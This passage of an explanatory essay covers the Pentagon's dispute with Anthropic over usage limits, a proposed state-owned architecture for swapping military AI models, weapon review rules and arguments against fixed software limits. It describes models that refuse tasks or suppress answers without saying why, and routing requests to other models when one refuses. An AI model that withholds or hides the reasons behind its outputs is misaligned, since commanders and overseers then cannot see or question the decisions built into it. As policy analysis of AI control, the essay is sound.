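Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. Since January his memo has required them all to accept "any lawful use" in new contracts. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei described the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, so his view is weak evidence without the terms themselves.

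If OpenAI did combine permission for all lawful uses with a safety layer, it may have given up a contractual limit but kept one in the software. The Pentagon could then truthfully claim that no company restricted its lawful operations, and OpenAI that its safeguards remained. What the layer blocked and who could change it would determine which claim was right in practice. The Pentagon would be wise to settle both questions before a unit relies on the model, because the appeals court has treated training a model to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation.

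What counts as "lawful" can also change. Some of the most specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without congressional approval. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees to some that nobody has authorised yet.

### Models that the state can replace

One way to stop a supplier from setting limits is to make its model easy to replace. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that a state own the software around a model and treat the model as a spare part. By decision sovereignty they mean the state's control over six things:

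- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when to upgrade a model or go back to an old version
- what the system refuses to do
- the records of what it did
- final approval of any action

They argue that a supplier can weaken this control without meaning harm. It can build restrictions into a model, update the model at an inconvenient time, or threaten to withdraw it. It may not reveal why the model suppressed an answer. Staff may also slowly adjust their expectations to what the model will do, which is harder to notice than the rest.

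In one design, a request first passes through software that records where the data came from. State-owned software then chooses a model, which answers in a standard format. Other state-owned software checks the answer against military rules, and an authorised person decides whether to act on it. The system logs each step. If a supplier withdraws its model, the state can send the same requests to another without changing the later steps, because every model uses the same format.

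The design does not let the state override a model's refusals, which is the ability Anthropic's critics would most want. State-owned software can block a model's answer, but if a model has learned to refuse a task, the software can only try a different model, and every available model may refuse. To gain real control over refusals, the state would have to train a model itself or buy the right to retrain one.

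Replacing a model also takes time, because each tool that depends on it must be checked with the new one. If a command has 40 such tools and a specialist needs three days to check each, the work would take 120 working days for one person or 12 for a team of ten. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A command could be ready sooner if it regularly tested a second model, but it would have to pay for a model it hardly used.

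Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no trial. They also withhold the design's internal methods as trade secrets, so nobody can yet check whether it works. Their basic advice on standard formats, saved versions and a tested fallback is sound and fairly ordinary engineering. But the sovereignty they discuss is the state's, so operators would exchange a supplier's limits for a central office's unless that office let units choose among approved models.

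### When a change needs a new review

The Pentagon requires a weapon to pass reviews before troops can use it. A unit cannot waive these reviews, but it can change the weapon's settings afterwards, and some changes make the original review out of date.

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 edition requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, have changed so much that the risks are fundamentally different. Smaller changes made after operational testing require tests to confirm that the safety features still work.

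Settings can also determine whether the rules apply. A gun that waits for a person to approve each shot is semi-autonomous, but the same gun may become an autonomous weapon when its crew switches to automatic fire. The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Until they do, units will sometimes be unsure whether a new setting changes a weapon's category.

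A legal review determines whether a weapon, in its normal use, would break the law of war. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, and the usual reading also covers existing weapons that a state has significantly modified. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews anyway.

Hegseth has tried to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons through a memo of 28 September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and they can grant temporary approval when tests suggest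 that the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

The rule against repeat reviews is reasonable, because a second service gains little by redoing a good test, but material changes are hard to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic counter-drone gun mistakes one crewed aircraft in 10,000 for a drone. At a desert base where two aircraft pass each day, this will happen about once in 14 years. Near a city airport with 200 flights a day, it will happen about every 50 days. The risk is a hundred times greater near the airport, even though the gun's settings are the same. Officials who regard both places as "the same use" would see no need for a new review.

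A change of settings deserves a new review if it lets the system attack something new, removes the need for a person's approval, or takes the system outside the conditions in which testers measured its errors. Moving a threshold within an approved range would not require one. Lawyers could also approve ranges in advance, and they may have to for frequently updated software. If a developer issues an update every week and one legal team spends ten days reviewing each, the team will finish only seven reviews for every ten updates.

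### The case against fixed limits

Fixed limits can fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The order that stopped Patriot units from firing without permission in 2003 protected friendly aircraft but left troops exposed to missiles. A software limit can be worse than an order, because a commander can call headquarters about an order but may find nobody who can change the software in time. An emergency override helps if it requires two people and leaves a record. But if units use the override 30 times a month, either the limit is wrong or the units have begun to treat the override as the default.

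Limits built into software can also hide policy decisions from commanders. A route planner might leave out every road through one province because an official once decided that troops should stay away. The commander sees three routes and has no reason to suspect a fourth. The official's decision may have been right, but the commander can't question it without knowing about it. The planner could instead display the fourth route as forbidden and name the office that forbade it. Limits must sometimes be kept secret because an enemy could exploit them, but that is rarely a reason to hide them from the weapon's own commander.

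Responsibility is a further problem, because if a limit blocks a shot and people die, the commander may have to answer for a choice somebody else had already made. Hegseth's counter-drone memo offers a useful precedent. It gives every obstacle to approval a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to appeal. A software limit could also have an owner who answers for what it prevents as well as what it allows.

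These objections do not make a good case for removing the locks from nuclear weapons, where one unauthorised use would be a catastrophe and a President has several ways to send an order. They are stronger against limits on tools that staffs use every day, in situations nobody can list beforehand, and against limits set by suppliers, which cover only the supplier's own product. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance stopped applying to the Pentagon's work when the Pentagon moved that work to other models. If Congress passed the same ban, it would apply whichever supplier's model the Pentagon used.
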